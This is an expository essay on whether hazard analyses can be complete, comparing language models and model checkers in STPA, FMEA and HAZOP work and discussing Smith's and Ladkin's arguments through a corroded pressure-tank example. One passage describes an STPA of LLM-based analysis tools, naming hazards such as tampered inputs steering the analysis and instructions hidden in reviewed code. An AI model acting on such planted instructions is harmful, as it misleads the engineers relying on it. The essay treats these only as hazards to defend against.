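Language models can suggest causes of harm that an engineer's model does not contain. Developers train them on huge amounts of text, which can include accident reports, textbooks and published hazard analyses. The formal model of the pressure tank has four faults, so a model checker can combine only those four. A language model asked why such a tank might burst could also suggest corrosion, a weak weld or a fire in the control cabinet, because people have written about these problems in other tanks.

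Designers and operators at the Moerdijk chemical plant believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. A language model might have raised the possibility of a reaction, but it might also have repeated their belief if most of its training text reflected the same belief.

### No search and no stopping rule

A model checker stops once it has proved that nothing is left to find. A language model generates likely text until the answer seems finished, without keeping track of which combinations it has covered.

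Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, gave four language models descriptions of technical systems from 100 patents and asked for an STPA of each. Though told to be exhaustive, the models produced an average of only four scenarios per patent. Chen and Fleming then had an ordinary program list every combination of sensor, controller, actuator and type of unsafe behaviour, and the average rose to 111. Many of these may be harmless, since the program lists combinations without judging them, but the models had stopped long before they ran out of combinations. Chen and Fleming argue that without such a structure, a model has no principled way to tell when its list is complete, even with unlimited space to write.

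A free-form answer also has no stated vocabulary, so readers can't check that its list of hazards is complete the way they can check that Thomas's table for the train doors has all 16 rows.

Engineers can combine language models with model checkers. If a language model suggests the cabinet fire and an engineer finds it plausible, the engineer can add it to the tank's fault model. The model checker then works out what the fire can lead to.

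### Drafting, proposing and reviewing

Many tools use language models to write first drafts. For *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a set of test problems about diagnosing faults, experts wrote three fault trees by hand. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the other 123, which experts then reviewed. *From Documents to Database* (2025) describes a program that drafts FMEA tables from reference documents. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents free software that automates several STPA tasks. The paper reports high accuracy on analyses that engineers and researchers had built for real systems.

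*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of AI in FMEA, lists faster drafting and new ideas about failures as benefits of language models. But the models' risk ratings are inconsistent, and people still have to check the results.

Language models can also propose missing variables for a formal model. *IRIS* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a few variables, such as smoking, pollution and cancer, and searches the web for documents about them. GPT-4o then picks out from each document another variable that may affect the original ones or depend on them. *IRIS* keeps a candidate if most of the academic documents it finds support a causal link. It also keeps the candidates that appear most often with the original variables, relative to how common each one is.

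Feng and colleagues studied topics such as diseases and insurance, but engineers could use the same approach to extend a fault model. Both filters favour causes that people have already written about, so the program would tend to reject a cause that is new to everyone.

A third use is to review a list that people have written. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that engineers who see the AI's list first tend to think in its categories, spend their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard it left out. If they finish their own analysis before asking the AI for gaps, its list cannot narrow their first search.

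Siddique's argument is theoretical. He estimates that engineers would spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort checking the AI's list, but he did not measure this. He also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. That makes the concern plausible, but the consultants were not analysing hazards.

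### One pipeline, step by step

According to Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, simply asking a chatbot to list hazards does not suit safety engineering, partly because the answers often have an inconsistent structure. Newer tools therefore divide the work between a language model and an ordinary program. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe one that carries out STPA:

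1. An engineer writes a short description of the system and lists the commands its controllers might give. The tool can add common losses and hazards for fields such as cars or medical devices.
2. The language model drafts the losses, the hazards and the control structure.
3. An ordinary program creates four empty slots for every command of every controller, one for each way in which a command can be unsafe. A controller with five commands gets 20 slots.
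4. The language model fills each slot with an unsafe control action or explains why none applies.
5. The program creates another slot for each unsafe control action, and the language model writes a safety requirement to prevent it.
6. Automatic checks look for problems such as vague wording and references to unverified standards. If they find an error, the tool will not produce a PDF or send the analysis by email unless the engineer records a reason for overriding the block.

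The engineer can also have other language models analyse the same system and compare the results.

Step 3 prevents the language model from skipping a command in the control structure. But the language model drafts that structure in step 2, and if it leaves out a controller, the program creates no slots for that controller.

Tetteh and colleagues tried five language models on a car's automatic emergency brake, a drug infusion pump, and a drone's landing controller. Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system and GPT-4o only 45, although the tool ensured that every slot had an entry. Eight of DeepSeek-V3's answers broke off in the middle. The tool marked those slots "not applicable" and recorded the problem, so a table can have an entry in every slot and still be incomplete.

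The researchers also applied STPA to tools like their own, because a faulty analysis could lead to an unsafe design. The controllers here include the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer. The hazards include someone tampering with the system description to steer the analysis, and the tool sending out a report with unresolved errors. The researchers derived eight rules from such hazards, including one that the tool must log every request to the language model.

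They then tested whether language models analysing the tool would arrive at the same eight rules. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini covered three. However, the models' instructions already contained the rules. Without any rules in the instructions, the GPT-4o pair covered six in one run and an average of 4.7 over three runs, so copying cannot explain the whole result.

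The scoring was also crude, because a program searched the analyses for keywords. When a language model judged the results instead, its agreement with the keyword search was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### What the evaluations found

Early studies used the chatbots of 2023. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT apply STPA to automatic emergency braking and to a system for managing electricity demand. They found it unreliable without human help, but thought it might outperform human experts if people designed the process carefully. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) tested a language model on a simple water heater and had two experienced analysts judge the answers. According to Siddique, 64 per cent of the answers contained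 useful information.

Later results are also mixed. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini the same diagram of pipes and instruments and asked each for a complete HAZOP worksheet. They compared each worksheet with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid, and the rest made no sense for the plant.

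*Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, on STPA and on FRAM, a method that studies how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. Both models failed to use systems thinking and did not build on their own earlier answers. The second failure is serious in STPA because each step depends on the one before.

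The largest test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used newer models and 3,000 cases from the safety records of car projects. In every case, the car produces drive force when it should not, but details such as the road, weather, speed and other traffic vary. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, had to describe how this could cause harm and who would be at risk. Another language model scored their answers by comparing them with the engineers' versions, and on a sample of 180 answers its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers.

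The models were very good at identifying the people at risk, with average scores of up to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. No model averaged more than 0.2 on the chain of events leading to harm. The models often left out details that affect the danger, such as a bend or a slippery surface.

The models also had to rate the risk. When asked to write out their reasoning first, they wrongly put 41 per cent of the cases that needed a safety rating into the lowest category, compared with 15 per cent without written reasoning. This error is dangerous because the lowest category calls for no special safety measures.

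Wu and colleagues told the models which failure had occurred, so their test does not show whether a model can name a failure that engineers left out. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) comes closer to testing this. A language model wrote reports explaining engine faults, and it covered 34 per cent of the relevant causal chains without an FMEA to consult and 71 per cent with one. The model had evidently not learned, or did not recall, much of what specialists already knew.

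Language models can also miss hazards that arise from a combination of conditions. The models tested in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) reliably recognised when a single sensor reading was above its limit, but they consistently failed to give a precautionary warning when several readings were elevated together. Many latent failure paths combine conditions that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

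### The problem of scoring against a human list

None of these figures counts valid hazards that the experts missed. Suppose experts list 20 hazards for a new machine and a language model lists 30. Fifteen of the 30 are also on the experts' list, five are real hazards the experts missed, and ten are wrong.

The experts' list and the model's list together contain 25 real hazards, and each contains 20 of them, or 80 per cent. If researchers use the experts' list as the answer key, the experts automatically score 100 per cent, while the model is credited with 15 of 20 hazards, or 75 per cent, and half of its list is marked wrong. The entries marked wrong include the five real hazards that the experts missed, which are the model's most valuable suggestions.

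An answer key can also contain information that the model never received. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a car is travelling at 40 km/h on an urban road, 33 metres behind a slower one. The engineers' description says that the road goes downhill. The researchers count the model's answer as an error because it leaves out important context. The answer does omit the distance, but the scenario as printed does not mention a slope.

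Even matching two lists is difficult because people and models can use different words for the same hazard. Tetteh and colleagues' tool compares analyses by counting the words they share. When the researchers compared the analyses by meaning instead, the proportion of matching items rose by 43 to 61 percentage points.

A fairer test would mix the experts' and the language model's hazards into one list and ask other engineers to judge each item without knowing its source. The language model would then get credit for hazards the experts missed. But the judges might still reject a real hazard because they share a false belief with the experts, as could well have happened at Moerdijk.

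Real accidents provide a more reliable answer key. Researchers could give a language model the same task as the STPA team in the fertiliser plant study, with only the information available before the accident. They would need an accident that happened after the model's training, because the model might otherwise remember the accident report.

### Familiar systems and repeated runs

Memorized training text can also affect tests on standard examples. Qi and colleagues published their analysis of automatic emergency braking in 2023, so the newer models that Tetteh and colleagues tested on emergency braking in 2026 may have learned from that analysis or others like it. Feng and colleagues cite a similar concern about research on causes, where critics have called language models "causal parrots" that repeat relationships from their training text.

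A hazard that a language model reproduces from its training data is as useful to an engineer as one it infers. But good results on a familiar system may not carry over to a new design, where unnoticed hazards are more likely.

Running a model several times finds more, but some omissions persist. If each run has a probability p of finding an item, and the runs are independent, then the share of items found after m runs is:

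1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

We can test this assumption with Chen and Fleming's results. Before listing unsafe control actions, their models had to find the sensors, actuators and other control components in each patent. The researchers asked the models up to four differently worded questions and combined the answers. The table compares the share of components found with the share the formula predicts from the result for one question.

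| Questions asked | Predicted share found | Actual share found | Share of the list that was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6% | 65.6% | 57% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 87.8% | 33% |
| 3 | 95.9% | 90.7% | 22% |
| 4 | 98.6% | 92.1% | 17% |

The second question helped about as much as the formula predicts, but the third and fourth helped much less. After four questions, the models had missed 7.9 per cent of the components, over five times the predicted 1.4 per cent, probably because some components are hard to find however the question is worded.

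The longer lists also contained far more wrong or duplicate items. When the models checked each item against the patent, the share of correct items rose to 74 per cent. But the check also removed some real components, so the share of real components found fell to 81 per cent.

These conditions were fairly favourable because Chen and Fleming assume the document contains everything the model needs to find. A hazard the document does not mention could be harder to find, and repeated runs could all miss it for the same reason. Using models from different companies may help, but their training text probably overlaps, so they may share some omissions.

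### Removing a known cause

One way researchers test whether a language model can fill a gap in a description is to remove a known cause and check whether the model names it.

In *Hypothesizing Missing Causal Variables with LLMs*, Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2024) removed one variable at a time from seven existing causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. They asked several models, including GPT-4, to identify the missing variable. The graphs had between 5 and 37 variables and covered subjects such as cancer, car insurance and Alzheimer's disease.

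In the easiest version, the models chose the missing variable from a list whose wrong answers all came from unrelated subjects. GPT-4 was right every time on most of the graphs, but it could often have guessed the answer from the topic. In a harder version, the models had to name the missing variable without a list. They did well when it was a step between a cause and an effect, but less well when it was the original cause or the final effect.

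This makes sense, because a language model can infer a missing intermediate step from both its causes and its effects. If smoking leads to something that shows up on an X-ray, lung cancer is a natural guess. The model can infer a missing original cause only from its effects. Unfortunately, engineers often need to find missing original causes, such as the cabinet fire that disables both the sensor and the timer.

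The experiment was also easier than real hazard analysis because the language models were told that something was missing, whereas engineers usually do not know whether their system model has a gap. The graphs were mostly well-known research examples that may have been in the training data. But the language models were much weaker than those of 2026. Feng and colleagues report that their method, which searches for documents and checks the proposed variables against them, found missing variables more effectively than prompts alone.

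Tetteh and colleagues came closer to testing hazard analysis. They described a second AI tool, which reviews code changes and decides whether to accept them. The description listed the controllers and their commands but did not mention logging, fixed model versions, or attacks that hide instructions in the input. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 still produced requirements covering all three, as well as the rest of the eight rules. One requirement was that the tool treat every proposed code change as untrusted data.

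The weakness is that the instructions again contained the eight rules. The models seem to have applied the rules only where they were relevant, since the rules almost never appeared in analyses of ordinary equipment such as emergency brakes. But the researchers would need to repeat the test without the rules to find out whether the models could identify these hazards on their own.

A more convincing experiment could work like this:

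1. Collect unpublished designs in which engineers discovered a dangerous cause late, through a test or an incident.
2. Remove every mention of that cause, including protective devices that would give it away.
3. Ask the model for a fixed number of hazards, such as 30, without telling it that anything is missing.
4. Do the same for similar designs in which the cause cannot occur.
5. Give the descriptions to engineers who do not know the cases, and have independent judges assess all the answers without knowing who wrote them.

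The fourth step distinguishes analysis of the design from a standard list. If a model names "fire" for 80 per cent of the designs where fire is a danger and for 80 per cent of those where it is not, its answer does not depend on whether the design has that danger. The answer could still remind engineers to consider fire, as a printed checklist could.

Even this experiment could test only for causes that somebody eventually discovered. The researchers cannot include a hazard that nobody has found in the answer key, and the judges may not recognise it if it appears in the language model's output.

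## Why is the list complete only relative to the model?

When a search without a size limit ends, it proves that the list contains every minimal cut set for one top event in one model. It does not show whether the list covers the real system, and a faster computer would not change that. Language models can suggest causes for engineers to add to the model, but neither they nor a model checker can establish that the model is complete.

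### The argument

1. A search program examines only the states that the system model can describe and the steps that its rules allow. A state is a set of values for the model's variables and contains nothing else.
2. Some real causes of harm depend on something the model leaves out, such as a variable or a connection between parts. If nothing in the model stands in for the missing item, no run of the model corresponds to the way the harm comes about.
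3. The program therefore cannot list that cause, even if it searches every possible run.
4. Proofs and simulations compare the model with itself or with other descriptions in the same terms, so they cannot show that it leaves out nothing relevant.

The list is therefore complete only relative to the model. To claim more, engineers need evidence from outside the model, such as measurements, tests or experience with similar equipment.

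A list may still have no gaps, because a model may happen to include everything that matters, especially if the system is simple and familiar. But the search cannot show that the model does. Analyses done by hand cannot show this either, although the people doing them can stop halfway and remember something that is not on the drawing.

### A corroded tank

Suppose the pressure tank is a steel cylinder with a radius of 500 millimetres and walls 10 millimetres thick. When full, it holds fluid at a pressure of 1 megapascal, about ten times atmospheric pressure. For a thin-walled cylinder, the stress that pulls the wall apart is approximately:

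σ = pr / t

Here p is the pressure, r is the radius and t is the wall thickness. The stress in the new tank is 1 × 500 / 10 = 50 megapascals. If the steel breaks at 400 megapascals, the wall is eight times as strong as it needs to be.

Over the years, the fluid corrodes the steel from the inside. Once the wall is down to 1.25 millimetres, the stress at normal pressure is 1 × 500 / 1.25 = 400 megapascals, and the tank ruptures. The sensor, the timer and the pump are all working. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

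The formal model has no variable for wall thickness. Its variables can represent a state in which the pump has run for 56 seconds and the tank has ruptured, but under its rules the tank ruptures only after more than 60 seconds of pumping, so the program never reaches that state. The program reports the sensor fault together with the timer fault as the only minimal cut set, which is correct for the model.

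The tank with the calibration mode also ruptured without a broken part. The program found this problem, and returned the empty set, because the engineers had included calibration in the model.

The corroded tank can burst even if a proof of safety is valid. If the timer always works, a model checker can prove that the pump never runs for more than 60 seconds at a time. That is still true when the tank bursts, but the model's rule connecting pumping time to rupture is false. The engineers wrote that rule, and the program had no way to test it.

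### What proofs and simulations compare

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written about nuclear weapons systems, explains why a proof about a program does not settle how it will behave in the world. In October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon that the designers had not predicted.

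To prove a program correct, engineers write a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do, and then show that the program meets it. Designers who had not thought of the moon would leave it out of both the program and the specification. The two could still agree perfectly, so Smith sees no reason to believe that a proof would have exposed the problem.

Smith also gives the example of a program that has to split a number C into two factors. The specification asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. This meets the specification, and a proof can confirm that the program always will, but the programmer wanted 2 and 7. If the programmer adds that neither number may be 1, the program could still return −1 and −14. Smith proposes saying that such a proof establishes "relative consistency" instead of correctness, because it shows that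 two descriptions fit together.

Simulation has the same limitation. If the simulated world has no moon, the simulated radar station never receives an echo from one. Smith considers experience with the real system essential and a proof "at best added insurance". The blogger egdaylight points out that Leveson has since made a similar case. She writes that no complete discrete models of complex physical systems exist, and that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent.

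Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, thinks Smith goes too far. In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), he argues that a description can leave things out and still be exactly true. If he says that his jacket is red, for example, the statement is true whether or not he mentions the pockets. He also argues that engineers can prove some programs correct in the full sense, such as one that finds the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, because the requirement is purely mathematical and its author can state it exactly. He accepts that a missile warning system is different, because nobody can establish precisely that its requirements match what its users intend.

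The jacket example works for a single property, but a list of causes also implies that there are no others. An engineer can check whether the listed sensor and timer faults would rupture the real tank. But the claim that nothing else would rupture it covers everything that could happen to the tank, so a single omission makes it false.

### Five gaps

A model can fall short of the real system in at least five ways. The table gives an example of each for the pressure tank.

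| Gap | Example | Effect on the list for "rupture" |
|---|---|---|
| Missing variable | The model does not include the thickness of the wall. | Corrosion cannot appear as a cause. |
| Missing connection | Electrical noise from the pump motor keeps resetting the timer, but the model has no link between them. | The sensor fault alone is enough, but the list shows it only together with the timer fault. |
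| Missing fault mode | The pump keeps running after the controller switches it off. | This fault alone ruptures the tank, but the list leaves it out. |
| Missing unwanted outcome | Hot fluid from the outlet scalds a worker. | The list may be correct, but nobody has looked for causes of scalding. |
| Built system differs from the model | An installer connects the sensor to the wrong terminal, so its signal never arrives. | The timer fault alone is enough, but the list shows it only together with the sensor fault. |

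The tank model by Habermaier and colleagues has four faults, including a pump that fails to pump, but it omits a pump that fails to stop. They built the model to demonstrate a method, so the omission does little harm there, but it shows how easily a four-item list can miss a fault that would defeat both the sensor and the timer.

The categories overlap. An engineer could also describe corrosion as a missing fault mode of the tank, "the wall weakens". Separating the categories is useful mainly because engineers have to look for them in different places. A metallurgist may notice that the model ignores corrosion, and someone walking around the plant may notice that the timer is next to the motor. Repair records may include pumps that would not stop. Asking the people who will work near the tank may reveal an unwanted outcome that the analysis left out. No document about the design can reveal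 the installer's mistake, because the mistake is only in the tank as installed.

Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a report from Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, says analysts should know exactly which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated. He studied how completely one procedure met this standard during a chemical plant's construction and operation. Knowing which types remain uninvestigated is the hard part, because analysts can record that they did not look at scalding, but their record will omit any type of hazard that has never occurred to them.

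### Ladkin's completeness question

In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) asks, "Have you thought of everything?" and "If yes, how do you know?" He calls this the completeness question and thinks common methods such as HAZOP and FMEA cannot answer it. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) agree that these methods do not guarantee completeness, and believe that only a "system approach", covering people as well as plant, can provide it. But that approach also starts from somebody's description of the plant and the people, so the same question applies to it.

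In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2016) calls it odd that people say completeness is impossible when any decent method comes with a test of relative completeness. He recommends choosing an objective criterion, showing that the analysis has identified every hazard that meets it, and then asking what the criterion does not cover.

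His own method, Ontological Hazard Analysis (OHA), puts this into practice. An ontology here is a list of all the objects, properties and relations that can appear in the analysis. The chapter *OHA of a Pressure Tank* applies the method to the 18-object chemical tank, which has pipes for steam, hydrocarbon and catalyst.

1. The analyst lists the properties of the objects. The tank and its six pipes can each be intact or ruptured. Each of the six valves can be open, closed or partly open. The steam, the hydrocarbon, the catalyst and the product each have a temperature, a pressure and a quantity.
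2. The analyst defines the accident in this vocabulary: Ruptured(Tank).
3. The analyst works out which condition leads to the accident. The chapter excludes damage from outside, such as sabotage, and concludes that a rupture requires a pressure above some value N for some time T. The hazard is therefore Pressure(Tank) > N, and the safety requirement is Pressure(Tank) ≤ N.
4. The analyst traces the causes backwards. The pressure rises with the quantity and temperature of the product and, as the chemicals react, with time. The quantity of product depends in turn on how much steam and hydrocarbon enters the tank.
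5. The analyst adds protective equipment, which brings new objects into the vocabulary, and checks that no single failure disables the protection. The analysis then continues at this more detailed level.

At the first level, the model can represent 2⁷ × 3⁶ = 93,312 combinations, because each of the seven things that can rupture has two possible states and each of the six valves has three. None of these combinations includes wall thickness, and the analyst can see that by reading the list of properties, which fits on half a page.

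A corroded tank can rupture without excess pressure, contrary to the conclusion in step 3. The chapter gives the weak riveted joint as an example of this kind of limit. The first level also has no terms for a containment building or for keeping people away from the tank, although both are standard ways to reduce harm.

If someone then asks what the criterion leaves out and thinks of ageing steel, the analyst can add the property Thickness(Tank) and a rule for when a thin wall breaks. The method can then trace corrosion like any other cause. The list is still complete only relative to the model, but the method makes that dependence visible and gives people a short vocabulary to criticise. Criticising that vocabulary is easier than judging whether they have thought of every possible accident.

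### Extending the vocabulary in small steps

Ladkin also wants to control how the vocabulary grows. He starts with an extremely simple description of what the system should do and adds a little detail at a time. At every step, he requires a proof that the new description satisfies the previous one. If all the proofs hold, the detailed design does everything in the simple description, and only the simple description still needs a judgement about completeness.

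Ladkin's group used this approach on a protocol for mobile phones. They started with a queue, which is a sequence of items with one operation that adds an item at the end and another that removes the item at the front. Most computer science students learn this in their first semester, so a mistake in it would probably be noticed. The proofs connecting the queue to the real protocol took about 100 pages. Ladkin admits that the example was convenient, since sending messages reliably and in order is like a queue, and that other systems may not have such a simple core.

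In *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*, Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin describe a larger test on the network that connects a car's electronic devices. Their first vocabulary contained three objects, ten properties and one relation. They combined each of these 14 elements with 13 HAZOP guide-words, such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late", which gave 182 possible deviations. Many made no sense, and removing them left 59.

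Stuphorn and colleagues then tried to write each deviation formally. "The device transmits information in reverse", for example, became a formula in which the output is the inverse of the input. They could not write some deviations this way because the vocabulary lacked the necessary terms, and they used these failures to decide what to add. The network's shielding against interference was not on the first list, but it was on a later one.

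| Version of the vocabulary | Objects | Properties | Relations | Deviations it could express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 10 | 1 | 32.2% |
| Second | 6 | 31 | 2 | 84.25% |
| Third | 6 | 45 | 3 | 95.03% |

This is a practical way to find holes in a model. The guide-words prompt people to describe problems in ordinary language, which is richer than the formal vocabulary, and the problems that the vocabulary can't express show where it is too small. However, the 95 per cent is a share of the deviations the analysts put into words, not of all real hazards. The total leaves out any problem that no guide-word brought to mind.

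The same paper applies the method to the rules by which dispatchers and drivers run trains on lightly used German railway lines without signals. The analysis began with the rule that two trains may not occupy the same section of track at once, except in special circumstances. It ended with program code and a proof for every step in between. Stuphorn and colleagues conclude that no risk remains in the logic of the program's design, but that some remains in the hardware, the communications, the compiler that translates the code, and whether people use the system as intended. They regard these as generic risks, which engineers can assess with data from other, unrelated projects. They worked at Causalis, where Ladkin is a director, so an independent test would be more convincing.

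In his 2016 message, Ladkin mentions that several people analysed the same example from one of Leveson's books. The computer scientist Daniel Jackson used formal analysis and concluded that the book's hazard analysis was incomplete. Jan Sanders then applied Ontological Hazard Analysis and found features that Jackson's analysis had missed too. Ladkin offers this as evidence for his method, but it is also a reason not to assume that Sanders's analysis was complete.

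Ladkin later quotes a reply from another participant, Drew Rae, who accepts that analysts can in theory settle whether a list is complete within a model if they can create a complete causal model for the properties of interest and keep it accurate. His claim depends almost entirely on that condition. Even a model of the corroded tank that was accurate on the first day would no longer be accurate some years later.

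### Models that allow more than the real system can do

Engineers do not have to name every cause. An over-approximation can cover real behaviour even if nobody has predicted the details.

Engineers can let the tank's faulty sensor return any value at any moment, instead of giving it one fault, in which it never reports that the tank is full. This covers a stuck sensor, a loose wire, radio interference and an insect nest in the housing. It also covers causes that nobody has thought of, because the controller responds only to the signal it receives, whatever caused it. This is an exception to the idea that a search finds only what people have named.

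Ladkin describes a similar device for computer hardware. Suppose that the system should satisfy condition P as long as its hardware works. Engineers can then write the specification as:

Q = (the hardware has failed) or P

Nobody has to list the ways a chip can break, because "the hardware has failed" covers all of them. If the system satisfies Q but not P, the fault must be in the hardware. Ladkin adds that no similar catch-all protects against mistakes in the requirements.

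Letting the sensor return any value is an over-approximation that covers only causes acting through the sensor's signal. It leaves out the corroded wall and even some faults inside the sensor. For example, a short circuit in the sensor could cut the power to the controller, and a bad seal could let fluid leak out of the tank. Engineers still have to know which of these other routes to failure exist.

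A model that allows more behaviors also produces more false alarms. Suppose engineers, to be safe, allow wrong readings even when the sensor is working. The program then reports that the timer fault alone can rupture the tank, although a working sensor would stop the pump in time. One such entry is easy to dismiss, but a long list takes time to review and may lead engineers to ignore warnings.

At the extreme, engineers could write a model in which the tank can rupture at any moment for any reason. This model would cover corrosion, sabotage and falling aircraft, but the search would always return the same result, that the tank can rupture, and the engineers would learn nothing about how to prevent it. To prove anything useful, they have to exclude some behaviour from the model, and each time they do, they are claiming that the real tank won't behave that way.

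The logic can be written in one line. Let R be the set of all the ways the real system can behave, described in the model's terms, and let M be the set of runs the model allows. An over-approximation requires:

R ⊆ M

If R, the set of the real system's behaviours, lies inside M, the set of the model's runs, then every real behaviour is also a run of the model. In that case, if no run in M reaches the top event, the real system cannot reach it either. The program searches M thoroughly but has no access to R, so engineers have to study the real system to support the claim that R lies inside M.

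### Assumptions treated as faults

Engineers can also turn their assumptions into faults. The 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook* assumes, for instance, that the pressure tank's pipes and wires never fail. An analyst can add a yes-or-no variable, d, which is true if an assumption, A, does not hold, and replace A in the model with:

d or A

This has the same form as Ladkin's specification for faulty hardware. The model assumes A and behaves as before unless d is true. The program treats d like any other fault, so if breaking the assumption can cause a rupture, d will appear in the list of minimal cut sets.

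The method can catch the corroded tank if the engineers have written down the assumption that the wall can always withstand normal pressure. They negate it, run the search, and get a new minimal cut set with a single entry, "the wall cannot withstand normal pressure". They don't need to think of corrosion, because the entry covers any cause of a weak wall, including a bad weld, a crack or the wrong grade of steel. Since it is the only entry in the set, they can also see that neither the sensor nor the timer protects against a weak wall.

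This makes the method one of the better ways to deal with missing causes. Negating a single assumption takes little computation, but each additional assumption doubles the number of combinations, as any new fault does. A more important limitation is that the engineers have to write an assumption down before they can negate it. In the original example, the rule about 60 seconds of pumping makes the strength of the wall seem like a fact about tanks, so a reader could easily miss that it is an assumption.

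Smith shows how many assumptions usually stay unwritten. He imagines a refrigerator contract that specifies temperature, volume, power consumption and price. The buyer also expects the refrigerator not to weigh more than a ton or fling out projectiles when someone opens the door, but would hardly think to say so. Its use has unwritten conditions too, since it may not keep its temperature if someone puts a running toaster inside, turns it upside down or takes it into space. People rely on common sense to fill in such conditions, and Smith doubts that anyone could state them all.

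Such assumptions can cause trouble in ordinary situations. Smith once saw a tractor caught halfway across an intersection when the lights changed in favour of the crossing traffic. The designers had assumed that vehicles would cross faster than that. If they had listed this assumption, someone could have asked which vehicles might be too slow. Language models may help by suggesting unwritten assumptions for engineers to consider.

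### Could physics supply a complete model?

Perhaps engineers do not need to guess which variables matter, because physics already provides them. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that the Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity, accounts for everything in everyday experience. His claim covers energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Corrosion falls well inside this range because it is a chemical process, and a chemical bond involves fewer than ten electronvolts. A description of the tank in terms of its particles would therefore include every variable needed to describe the wall.

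Even if Carroll is right, nobody can calculate how a steel tank behaves from the equations for its particles. Engineers use simpler theories of metals and fluids. Sometimes they know exactly what a simplification leaves out and why it does not matter. For instance, they can ignore the gravitational attraction between water molecules when calculating when water freezes, because it is far too weak. But whether many other simplifications work depends on the task and on measurements. The formula for stress in the tank's wall works well if the wall has the same thickness everywhere. It underestimates the stress in a wall with a deep rust pit, and nothing in the result reveals the error.

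A supporter of the physics approach could reply that a proof does not have to follow every particle. For a weight on a frictionless spring, physics gives a limit that holds forever. If the weight has mass m and speed v, the spring has stiffness k and the weight is a distance x from its resting position, the total energy is:

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The energy stays constant and neither of its terms can be negative, so we know without simulating the spring that the distance can never exceed √(2E/k).

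Engineers can use similar limits on the tank, such as choosing a pump that physically cannot produce more pressure than the tank can withstand. No fault in the sensor, timer or controller, not even one that nobody has imagined, would then burst a sound tank. This protects the tank much better than a list of control faults does. But engineers still need to know how much pressure the tank can withstand, and corrosion reduces that amount every year.

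The laws of physics also do not specify the starting conditions. They describe what follows from a given state of the tank, but not how thick the wall is at every point, which impurities are in the steel or what an operator will do tomorrow. Engineers can measure some of this, but first they have to decide what to measure. They also have to decide what counts as harm, such as an injury to a worker, because the equations do not define it.

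The same difficulty arises in software, even where the physics hardly matters. Suppose a company wants to prove that its program cannot damage anything else on the internet. A series of ordinary requests from the program might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the company would need an exact description of that database and of every other system the program can reach.

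An incomplete model can be good enough to trust with people's lives. Engineers design bridges with equations and tables whose limits they know, and bridges rarely collapse. But engineers have tested these models on many bridges, and their confidence comes from that experience as much as from the equations. It carries over less well to a design unlike anything they have built before.

### Reasons to trust a model

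If a search cannot show that its model is adequate, engineers need a separate argument that it is. In *The Illusion of Method*, Lisagor, Sun and Kelly (2010) treat the result of any safety assessment, including fault tree analysis, as a hypothesis about how the system will behave when something fails. Engineers can compare this hypothesis with the design, test data and experience of similar systems, but they cannot fully prove it.

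Lisagor and colleagues then explain why people trust fault trees anyway. Analysts build them according to published rules, such as always looking for the immediate cause. They are trained, they know the typical mistakes from decades of use, and other people can review each step of the tree. In 2010 the newer methods, in which a program derives the results from a model, had little of this. There was hardly any public guidance and not enough experience to show which systems the methods suited.

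Reviewing the model one component at a time is not enough, because whether a component's description is good enough depends on where engineers use it, and some behaviour arises only when components are combined. Lisagor and colleagues suggest simulating selected cases so that reviewers can see how the whole model behaves. This fits Smith's view of simulation, because the useful comparison happens when an experienced engineer watches the simulation and says that a real tank would not behave that way.

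They also list four statements that sound like reasons to trust a model but are not. The first is that a model must be valid if engineers base it on the design and build the system as designed. The second is that a formal language makes the model correct by construction, and the third is that formal methods guarantee the results. The fourth is that a tool raises no new problems if it produces ordinary fault trees, since engineers have long trusted those. Engineers could copy the model of the corroded tank faithfully from the drawing, write it in a formal language, check it with a proven algorithm and print the result as an ordinary fault tree, and the model would still contain nothing about the wall.

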